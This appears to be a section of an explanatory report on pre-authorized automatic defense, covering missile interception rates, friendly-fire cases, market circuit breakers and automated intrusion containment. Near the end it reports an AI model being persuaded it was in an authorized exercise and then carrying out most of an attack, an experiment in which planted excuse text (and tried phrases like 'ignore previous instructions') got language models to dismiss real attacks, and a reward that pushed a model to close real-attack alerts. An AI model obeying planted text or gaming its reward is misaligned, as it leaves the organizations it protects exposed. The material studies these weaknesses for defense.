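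In April 2024 Iran sent about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. About nine of the ballistic missiles landed, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). More than 92 percent did not, but some of those may have broken down on the way. When Iran attacked again in October 2024, Iranian officials gave a figure of 200 missiles, while Israel's military counted about 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the other 20 failed by themselves. If so, a tally that starts from 200 and treats every missile that didn't land as a defensive success credits the defense with 20 missiles it never had to stop.

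During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel. INSS put the success rate against missiles at about 95 percent for one Saturday's barrages. The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* put it at around 90 percent for the whole war. The Israel Ministry of Defense's later review, *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*, gave 86 percent for missiles and over 99 percent for drones. The ministry had helped develop the systems it was judging, but its missile figure was the lowest of the three.

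If the 86 percent figure is right, about 77 missiles were not intercepted. The Times of Israel counted at least 31 impacts in populated areas, so most of the rest presumably fell on open ground, where a defender may choose not to intercept them. France 24 located 36 impacts from photographs and video, four of them on military targets, and reported that the army had ordered the media not to publish images of strikes on or near such targets.

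The share of missiles that got through also rose during the war, from 8 percent in the first six days to 16 percent in the second half, even though Iran was firing fewer. An average for the whole war hides this doubling. Ynet's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war* takes the figures, which exclude failed launches, from JINSA, a Washington institute that supports US–Israeli defense cooperation.

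Israel's reported success rate against missiles in the war that began on February 28, 2026 depends heavily on what counts as a hit. By March 27 the Israeli military was claiming a rate of about 92 percent, with 9 hits by missiles carrying a single warhead and 30 cases of cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Federico Borsari, a defense analyst who cites those numbers in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles*, calls the Israeli data "fragmentary". A later military tally, in Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), listed about 550 missiles and 90 impacts, 64 of them from cluster missiles. By that count, 84 percent of the missiles caused no impact. Counting only the tally's five major impact sites from heavy missiles would raise the rate to 99 percent.

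At first, the United Arab Emirates reported unusually clearly what had happened to incoming missiles and drones. At one point in early March, according to Al Jundi's *Ministry of Defence*, its defense ministry had detected 174 ballistic missiles. Its forces had destroyed 161, and the other 13 had fallen into the sea. They had therefore destroyed 93 percent of the missiles detected, or 100 percent of those that didn't fall into the sea. They had also intercepted 645 of 689 drones, and the other 44 had landed on Emirati territory. The Emirati newspaper Aletihad later reported only that the defenses had "engaged" 457 ballistic missiles and 2,038 drones, so it is unclear how many they hit.

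*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited reported interception rates of 80 to 90 percent in some Gulf states. It noted that the United States had not independently verified these rates, which might include missiles shot down by American forces. Ukraine's rates were in the same range when it had enough air-defense systems. By the time the paper was published, Gulf states were reportedly running low on interceptors. Faster authorization does not fix that shortage, and it may use up interceptors sooner if the rules are loose.

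An independent count by the conflict monitor ACLED gives a much lower figure, but it is not comparable with a percentage of missiles because ACLED treats an attack as one event whether it involves a single drone or hundreds of missiles. ACLED recorded 1,726 Iranian strikes up to June 2, 2026, of which 878, or 51 percent, were interceptions, according to Newsweek's *100 Days of Iran War* (2026).

Most of the missile-by-missile counts fall between 80 and 95 percent, which is good evidence that defenses with heavily automated detection, tracking and assignment can stop most of a large attack. The counts are weaker evidence about advance authorization itself, because none of them separates shots fired automatically from shots that a person approved. Better radar, more interceptors and Israeli air strikes on the launchers also helped.

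The Red Sea provides a partial comparison. The War Zone found that US warships and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement by the time of the first reported Phalanx shot against a Houthi drone or missile. So Phalanx, the gun that can fire without an order, accounted for very few of those shootdowns. Crews made nearly all of them with longer-range weapons, which usually leave more time for a decision.

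### When the defense hit its own side

The clearest case of an automatic gun firing at the wrong target happened on February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War. The British destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke ashore and warned nearby ships of an incoming missile, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of material that reflect radar and draw missiles away. The chaff drifted between the Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett, whose Phalanx gun was set to engage automatically. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the gun locked on to the chaff and fired, hitting the Missouri with 20 mm shells.

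Although people raised the false alarm and put the gun in automatic mode, automation was at fault for the shot itself, because nobody chose chaff as a target. The rule worked as designed, but its designers or users had not allowed for a friendly ship beyond a cloud of the fleet's own decoys.

On June 4, 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E bomber that was towing a practice target on a long cable. Both aviators ejected safely. The Yugiri had fired an American-made automatic anti-missile gun, and a Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The Japanese inquiry later blamed human error by the gunnery officer and the captain, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported. The exercise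 had also put a friendly aircraft in line with the gun's intended target.

A much better documented case occurred in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18F that was returning to its aircraft carrier after a Houthi attack. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The two aviators ejected just before the missile hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's findings.

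The investigation blamed the captain's decision to fire, which it called "neither responsible nor prudent". It also found that the IFF equipment and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing. The sailors on duty did not know the IFF system was down. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. In the previous 45 days, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the carrier group it was supposed to protect. Other crew members could have told the captain he was wrong, but they did not clearly understand the situation either.

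So a human decided to fire, based on bad information from machines. The strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Navy officials said the IFF problem also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The investigation does not settle whether a fully automatic mode would have made the same mistake with the same data or held fire under a tighter rule.

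The largest recent case remains unresolved. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the Iranian attacks of March 2026 and that all six crew members survived. Unnamed officials have since blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). If they are right, a pilot made the mistake and no automatic ground system was involved. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* notes that neither military had confirmed which weapon was used.

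Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports a separate explanation from Iranian pilots. In a June interview on Iranian state television, three men with hidden faces, who had an obvious reason to claim credit, said they had flown into Kuwait in two jets and caused the confusion.

The Missouri incident is the only one of these four cases in which an automatic system clearly chose the wrong target. This doesn't show that automation is safer in general, because crews use automatic fire sparingly and nobody has published how many hours each mode was used. In all four cases, something friendly was where the defenders expected an enemy or a target.

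### Toward more automation

Faster weapons would not remove some of the delays in responding to drones. For 17 consecutive nights in December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that the base detected them but could not establish their intent, and that no one there had the authority to act. An order given in advance would have provided that authority, but it would also have needed a rule for drones that might belong to hobbyists.

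In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. No one fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. The difficulty was telling the two drones apart, and automatic fire under a loose rule could have destroyed the friendly one. Israel's defense ministry reports better results against drones after upgrades to Iron Dome and a test against swarms in March 2025, but it does not say in its review how much of the firing was automatic. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe a new American laser that can receive targets from several kinds of radar. A laser must stay on one drone for seconds, so another system or a person has to choose which drone to target first.

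The US government is planning Golden Dome, a missile defense shield for the whole country that would include interceptors in orbit. On September 14, 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. He said that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more ..."

An interceptor in orbit can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, a few minutes at most, and only if the interceptor is within range. In a large attack, software would have to match hundreds of launches with interceptors in seconds. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) that the system must make such decisions without human input. Guetlein's version leaves more room for human decisions,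 at least before a crisis.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program and work in the industry that hopes to build it, but they object that Guetlein did not say who would move the slider he described. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, and an adversary might learn what prompts that decision. They also ask what happens if an object looks like both a missile launch and debris. They want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel's Home Front Command does for public warnings, which go out within seconds of a radar detection without human involvement. That precedent supports only part of their case, because a mistaken interception could destroy a harmless rocket, a more serious error than sending people to shelters unnecessarily.

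The first large tests of the command system checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But Gopalaswamy and Dant found no contract awarded so far for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon. Guetlein warned in August that work could stop in October without further funding, according to Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026).

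### Where rogue software differs

A defender against rogue software lacks most of the advantages that make automatic fire workable. A missile can be recognized by its speed and heading, but an intruding program can move through a network with a valid password and ordinary tools, as the AI agents that Unit 42 tracked did. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, points out that autonomous operations consist of steps that each look permissible, such as scanning one machine or opening one file, while the harm comes from the sequence. A rule that checks each step separately, as a doctrine statement checks each track, could let the whole attack through.

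Unlike the empty sea around a warship, a company's network is also always full of friendly traffic, because thousands of employees and programs use it all day. The guns and missiles described above went wrong when there was friendly traffic in the zone they defended. Software usually can't predict the equivalent of an impact point either. It may detect that an intruder has reached a server, but not whether the intruder aims to steal data, destroy it or simply hide there.

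A defensive AI can also be vulnerable to persuasion. Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff because chaff reflects radar, but nobody could have talked it into holding fire. Oktenli notes that in an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an attack on about thirty organizations. A rogue system might try the same approach on the AI meant to stop it. Oktenli therefore wants a mechanism outside the model to enforce limits on what the model may do.

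Success is also harder to confirm against a rogue program than against a missile. A ship's radar can show within seconds that a missile has broken up over the sea. After a defender deletes a rogue program from one computer, copies may remain on others, including machines that the defender does not own and has no right to search.

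## Automatic trading halts in financial markets

Stock exchanges also authorize an automatic response in advance, but theirs is a pause that gives people time to decide, whereas nobody can reconsider a shot once a Phalanx gun has fired it. When a circuit breaker stops trading, buyers and sellers have some minutes to find out why prices are falling, cancel orders they no longer want and place new ones.

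### How the US rule works

The US market-wide circuit breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' shares. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the exchanges for the day. The 7 and 13 percent thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. on, so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m.

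The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and large trading firms, describes the steps in a halt. The company that runs the index publishes a new value every second, and software compares it with the three thresholds. When the index crosses one, the software alerts the exchanges, which halt the stocks they list. Traders can still enter and cancel orders, but nothing trades. Each stock then reopens with an auction that matches the waiting orders.

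The rule halted trading in more than 9,000 stocks on each of four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where S&P 500 futures trade, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff listened on a conference call and halted trading by hand, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. CME's staff already had the authority to halt trading, so the delay came entirely from the time they took to hear about each halt and act on it.

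The trigger can also lag behind the market. On March 9, 2020, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down 7 percent at about 9:10 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, but the halt came only at 9:34:13. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, explains that the official index uses a stock's previous closing price until the stock first trades that day, and that the New York Stock Exchange opens its stocks partly by hand. Up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01.

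### Setting the thresholds

The rule dates from the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 percent. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that required funds to sell more futures as prices fell, although later studies questioned how much it contributed. The commission also observed that markets had partly stopped working anyway as buyers ran out, and it preferred halts designed in advance to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

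In a planned halt, traders know from the start when they can expect to trade again, but in an unplanned halt they may not. When a cooling fault at a data center stopped trading at CME on November 28, 2025, the exchange's notice gave no reopening time, as quoted in investingLive's *Ongoing issues have halted trade at the CME for an extended time* (2025).

The exchanges set the 1988 thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then 12 and 19 percent. Share prices then rose, and by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5 percent. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but these were still too low. On October 27, 1997, the rule halted trading for the first time, after a fall of 4.54 percent. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The 90-day limit on the invented company's laptop rule guards against the same problem of a rule becoming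 outdated.

Regulators then approved thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and lowered them to the present levels in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made the current rule permanent in 2022. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) requires yearly tests, a report within six months of any halt, and a review whenever the market falls more than 5 percent.

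### Five seconds in May 2010

The 2012 change followed the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading volume rose. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

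At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic pauses trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini more than 6 index points. A stop order can be an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the drop.

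The timing makes it likely that the five-second pause helped, though a single episode can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the pause presumably helped by giving other trading programs time to place buy orders. The fund's own program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

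The pause also covered only futures. Some individual stocks and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Exchanges later canceled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell about 9 percent and the threshold was 10. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, since that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

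Regulators and exchanges responded with halts for single stocks. The first version, described in PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, halted trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. They keep trades within 5 or 10 percent of the stock's price over the previous five minutes, according to Sifat and Mohamad's *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (2020). Trading can pause when the price reaches the edge of the band. Because the band moves with the price, a stock that falls gradually can still lose half its value in a day. The market-wide rule, by contrast, measures the total fall since the previous close.

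### Did the halts of March 2020 calm the market?

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

These figures come from the MWCB Working Group. Halts are meant to prevent panic and disorder, and share prices had good reason to fall in March 2020, so the index's further fall after every halt doesn't mean the halts failed.

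In *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), the World Federation of Exchanges compared trading before and after the halts, using stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. The federation is the exchanges' industry group, so it has an interest in finding that their rules work.

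The SEC was less sure when it reviewed a similar before-and-after analysis by the MWCB Working Group. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, which left little or no earlier trading to compare. Share prices also tend to swing most at the opening and then settle, so trading might have grown calmer without any halt. After the midday halt of March 18, volatility seems to have risen in some securities. The SEC found the evidence of calming inconclusive but said the halts did not appear to have harmed the market.

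*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which can deal with this problem. This design measures the change after an event and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period, which removes patterns common to both. Finding a good comparison group is hard when a halt stops every US stock at once. The study found that the halts raised volatility immediately after reopening, widened spreads (the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell), and increased trading volume, especially purchases of stocks that had fallen sharply.

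Both studies could be right if trading was rough in the first minutes after reopening and then settled. The extra buying is the best evidence that the pauses worked as intended, since we would expect it if some investors used the time to look for bargains.

### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker might also cause the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose a fund manager wants to sell 10,000 shares gradually over the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. The index has fallen 6.5 percent, and at 7 percent the market will close until the next day. Waiting could mean holding the shares overnight, so the manager sells them all at once. If enough others do the same, their rush to sell before the halt pushes the index down to 7 percent. Economists call this the magnet effect.

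The best-known case is China's in January 2016, when a new rule halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it moved 7 percent. On January 4, the rule's first day, the index hit the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7 percent threshold at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it hit 5 percent at 9:42 a.m. and 7 percent at 9:58, about a minute after the halt ended. Regulators suspended the rule from January 8, after four trading days.

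In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures from those days. As the index approached a threshold, sudden jumps too large for normal volatility to explain became more likely, but prices became no more likely to fall and ordinary volatility did not rise. More traders wanted to trade at once, while the supply of orders to trade against did not grow. In a control period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have set off a halt, jumps did not become significantly more likely near the same level.

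That control makes this better evidence than the timing of the two crashes alone, but the evidence covers only four days, when investors were already nervous. The CSI 300 had lost 45 percent between June and August 2015, and some of the January selling would probably have happened under any rule.

The US evidence is mostly against a magnet effect, but it is weaker than it looks. The MWCB Working Group found no such effect, partly because the index kept falling past 7 percent and then stopped short of 13. But the theory is about what traders do before a threshold, and on March 16 they had only one second of regular trading before the halt. In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, Kodres looked at the same days and thought the magnet effect was at work because prices had fallen faster as they neared 7 percent, though she acknowledged that it was hard to say what would have happened without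 the rule. Sifat and Mohamad's survey also found the wider evidence mixed.

The spacing of the thresholds probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. In China, a trader returning after the 5 percent halt was only 2 percentage points from being shut out for the day. In the United States, traders have much less reason to rush after the 7 percent halt, because the market must fall another 13 points before it closes for the day, and the threshold in between triggers only another 15-minute halt.

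If the United States had used China's two-point gap between thresholds in March 2020, with a 15-minute halt at a 7 percent loss and closure at 9 percent, the market would have closed early on three of the four days, even if traders had not changed their behavior. On March 18, it would have closed at a 9 percent loss, and investors would have missed the recovery to a 5.2 percent loss.

The United States had made a similar mistake. In October 1997 its thresholds were falls of about 4.5 and 7.2 percent. The index reached the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt, and because it was late in the day, this closed the market. SEC staff later thought the narrow gap between the thresholds and the threat of closure might have added to the selling.

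Even with wider spacing, circuit breakers have drawbacks. Hui Chen of MIT and his co-authors modeled the same market with and without a circuit breaker, and MIT Sloan reports that the mere presence of one generally lowered prices. Investors may pay less for shares that they might be unable to sell when they most want to.

### Halts in a market run by software

Trading halts have recently become frequent in South Korea. On November 6, 2026, the Korea Exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes after its main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 percent within three minutes of opening. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The US rule, by contrast, triggered no halts from 2012 until March 2020. Frequent halts may mean that the threshold is too low for current conditions, as it was in the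 United States in 1997, or that the market has had ten days bad enough to justify a halt.

Soon after trading resumed, the exchange also imposed a "sidecar", a separate curb on program trading, in which computers place the orders. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that it did so at 9:34 a.m. Unlike a full halt, a sidecar restrains software while letting people keep trading.

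As software does more of the trading, it becomes harder to justify a long halt as time for people to think. Connault points out that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction. But he saw signs that people were at work during the halt of March 9, 2020, such as large batches of orders canceled together when nothing else in the market had changed. In overnight trading, CME now halts its US stock-index futures for two minutes when they move more than 3.5 percent within an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. Two minutes is enough time for a trader to shut down a faulty program, but probably not to work out how much a piece of news should change prices.

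### Why markets are a favorable case

A trading halt stops everyone from trading on the exchange, including whoever is causing the trouble. By contrast, when the invented company disconnects a laptop, an intruder who has already reached another machine keeps working. Traders will still move to any related market that stays open, as Kodres notes, so the US rule halts stocks and options together, and CME halts its futures too.

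The exchange can also halt trading without deciding who is to blame. When the fund sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 to hedge its investments, Stop Logic paused the market without anyone judging whether the fund was careless, malicious or right about prices. A defender who wants to shut out one suspicious user has to make that kind of judgment, and may get it wrong.

A 15-minute halt also ends automatically, which limits the harm from a false alarm. Investors who urgently need cash still lose out, but Kodres writes that the halt gives the clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, time to check that its members can pay and to demand more money from them. False alarms should also be rare, because one odd trade barely moves an index of 500 stocks. For the same reason, an attacker would find it expensive to trigger the halt on purpose.

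Markets also close every night and every weekend, so traders are used to times when they can't trade, and a 15-minute halt merely annoys investors. Hospitals and power grids run all the time, and a stop of that length could kill a patient.

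## Automated containment of computer intrusions

A company's security software has to find the account or machine that an attacker controls and cut off only that one. Unlike a stock exchange, a company can't stop everything at every alarm, because the shutdowns would soon do more harm than the intruders.

### A stolen login, from first signal to release

Suppose an employee of the invented company clicks a link in an email at 9:00. The link leads to a fake login page. The attacker's server passes the employee's password to the real page, so the login works, and the server keeps a copy of the session. The company's software records three signals: a click on a link from an unknown sender, a connection from the employee's laptop to an unfamiliar internet address, and at 9:04 a sign-in to the employee's account from somewhere new. None of these is strong evidence of an attack, since people open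 links and visit new websites all day, and some sign in from hotels.

The attacker's server relayed the login, so the sign-in came from the same internet address that the laptop had just contacted, and this shared address links the signals. Partyka (2024), in *Microsoft Defender XDR automatic attack disruption*, joins a link click, a device connection and a risky sign-in in this way.

The software then has to score the combination. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, uses a simple formula for this. Each signal gets a weight

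w = s / (1 + f/10),

where s is the signal's own score, from 0 to 1, and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A rule that fires constantly therefore counts for little. Each new signal raises the risk r attached to the employee:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

If the click, the connection and the sign-in score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, and their rules fire 10, 50 and 5 times a day, their weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The first two bring the risk to 0.46, below the 0.7 at which Canale's software raises an alert. The sign-in raises the risk to 0.78, which triggers an alert. If the software had not linked the laptop to the account, the sign-in alone would have produced a risk of 0.6, too low for an alert.

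Canale found that intrusion risk scores are useful for ranking alerts but make poor probabilities, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean a 78 percent chance of an attack. The score also has to fade with time, or harmless anomalies add up. In his tests, letting it halve every 24 hours instead of every hour raised the number of false positives from about 10 a day to 120.

The software then checks the policy to see whether the company has approved this action in advance. Suppose the policy lets it suspend an ordinary account at a risk of 0.75 or more, but never act on the accounts that run the payroll. The employee's account qualifies for suspension, so the software suspends it at 9:05.

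Suspending the account does not stop a malicious program that is already running on the laptop (CyberExperts, 2026). To stop it, the software also has to isolate the laptop, which takes the employee offline. Microsoft Defender can do both automatically, and it keeps an isolated machine connected to the security services that staff need to investigate. Defender also has a milder option, in which protected machines refuse connections from a suspect account but the account stays active.

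An analyst reads the alert at 9:30 and phones the employee, who did not make the 9:04 sign-in. The analyst resets the password, checks what the intruder did and reactivates the account at 10:15. Defender also lets staff release accounts and devices once they finish investigating, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. If the employee had made the sign-in from a new phone on a hotel network, the analyst could have reactivated the account during the call, but the employee would still have lost about half an hour of work.

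### Fast containment in a simulated company

Canale built a simulated company to test a chain like this one, with a language model making the final judgment. He modeled the company on Google's published descriptions of its systems and gave it 200 employees and 343 devices. He planted 26 types of attack, including stolen sessions and insiders abusing emergency access, along with harmless activity that looks similar, such as engineers repairing an outage at night. The design came from his own essay, although his results count against parts of it.

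On an average day the simulated company produced about 422,500 log entries, which the detection software reduced to 4,732 signals and then 85 alerts. The language model received each alert with up to 25 of the log entries behind it, classified the activity as malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence level. This took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert. Language models are slower than ordinary code, as Hutchins points out, but that hardly matters here because the human reviewers took far longer.

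For the response experiment, Canale compared three policies on one simulated run with 73 attacks. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the software isolated the suspect at once if the model answered "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the model answered "benign", and sent the rest to a person. The third raised the required confidence to 0.95.

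| Policy | Attacks contained, of 73 | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Actions a day against harmless activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | Not reported |
| Automatic | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic, stricter | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 14 | 1.3 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast as human review but contained only about half as many attacks. No policy could have contained more than 39 of the 73 attacks, however fast the approval, because the other 34 raised no alert.

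The rest of the shortfall came from the model, which dismissed some real attacks as harmless. When Canale tested this judgment separately on the same run, Google's Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and a smaller Gemini model did so for 17, so no analyst would have seen those attacks. The gap between the human and automatic policies was 15 attacks, which is between 12 and 17.

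The automatic policy therefore let the model both cut off suspects and close alerts, and attacks got through because it could close alerts. A company could instead let the model only cut off suspects. People would then still review about 60 alerts a day (the 76 minus the 16 that led to automatic action), and they would presumably catch many of the attacks that the model dismissed. Canale did not test this version. It would save much less work, and saving analysts' work is a large part of why companies want such a model.

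The two medians are also hard to compare, because they describe different sets of attacks. By 28.7 minutes, people had contained 16 of their 32 attacks, while the software contained 17 in total. The two policies had therefore contained about the same number of attacks after half an hour, which is close to the average breakout time. The software was probably ahead before then, and people were ahead afterwards. Automatic containment is thus better than human review against an attack that does most of its damage in the first ten minutes, but worse against one that unfolds over a day.

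Two mistakes in 16 actions means one action in eight hit someone harmless, such as an engineer working on an outage. The stricter policy cut this to about one in eleven. But Canale scored only a day and a half of simulated time, so the difference is three mistakes against two, too few to show that the stricter threshold helped.

### Planted explanations and a fixed policy

An attacker can also get the model to dismiss an attack by planting text for it to read. Canale first tried crude instructions such as "ignore previous instructions", which almost never worked. He then had another AI model write the text over repeated attempts, with only the verdict as feedback. The texts that succeeded were ordinary excuses. In one, a program's name described it as authorized by the engineering team for an urgent fix and included a ticket number.

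The smaller Gemini model dismissed 19 of 46 attacks even without planted text. Within eight attempts, the attacker got it to dismiss 56 percent of the remaining 27, leaving only about 12 of the 46 that it did not dismiss. Gemini 4 was harder to fool. It dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text and 17 percent of the others after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share. Most attempts backfired against both models, which called the attack malicious, so an attacker who keeps trying also risks attracting attention.

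Canale's remedy is a fixed policy, written in ordinary code, that limits what the model may decide. Rare and severe signals go straight to an analyst, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model sees only the rest and may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. He tested this on three simulated periods with 209 attacks, of which the detection software found 127. The policy sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, and it cut false positives from 17.8 a day to 5.8. The attacker who planted excuses tried to hide seven of the 25 and failed each time. In two of these attacks, the attacker got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but each had also raised another alert that the attacker could not write to.

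The policy accounts for only part of the improvement. Canale had also improved the detection software's ability to link related accounts and machines. On one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37 percent of all attacks with the older detection software and 67 percent with the newer. On three new periods, Gemini 4 dismissed four attacks despite the policy. Canale did not repeat the response experiment with the policy in place. The policy helps keep attacks from being dismissed, but the analysts who receive them still take time to respond.

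The improved system was much worse at detecting new kinds of attack. It found 113 of 128 attacks (88 percent) of the types Canale had tuned its rules to detect, but 14 of 81 (17 percent) of the types he had held back from tuning.

Training the model on past cases improved results in some tests and worsened them in others. Canale trained a small open model on labeled alerts and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to a person. It lost 1 point for closing an alert about a real attack and earned half a point for sending one to a person. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, while sending it to a person earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4, so the reward favors closing an alert even when the model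 puts the chance of an attack at one in three.

Before reinforcement learning, that model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts about attack types it had never seen. Across six training runs, reinforcement learning raised that share to between 43 and 86 percent. The reward may have caused the increase, but Canale could not confirm this. A fivefold penalty for closing an alert about a real attack gave mixed results. A second round of training on labeled alerts lowered the share to 13 percent.

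### What a simulation can't settle

Canale's simulated company records everything and knows which device belongs to whom, which few real companies manage, so he describes his good results as best cases. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, his systems detected the activity of a team of authorized test attackers only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day. In the response experiment, he drew the human reviewers' delays from an assumed distribution of working hours.

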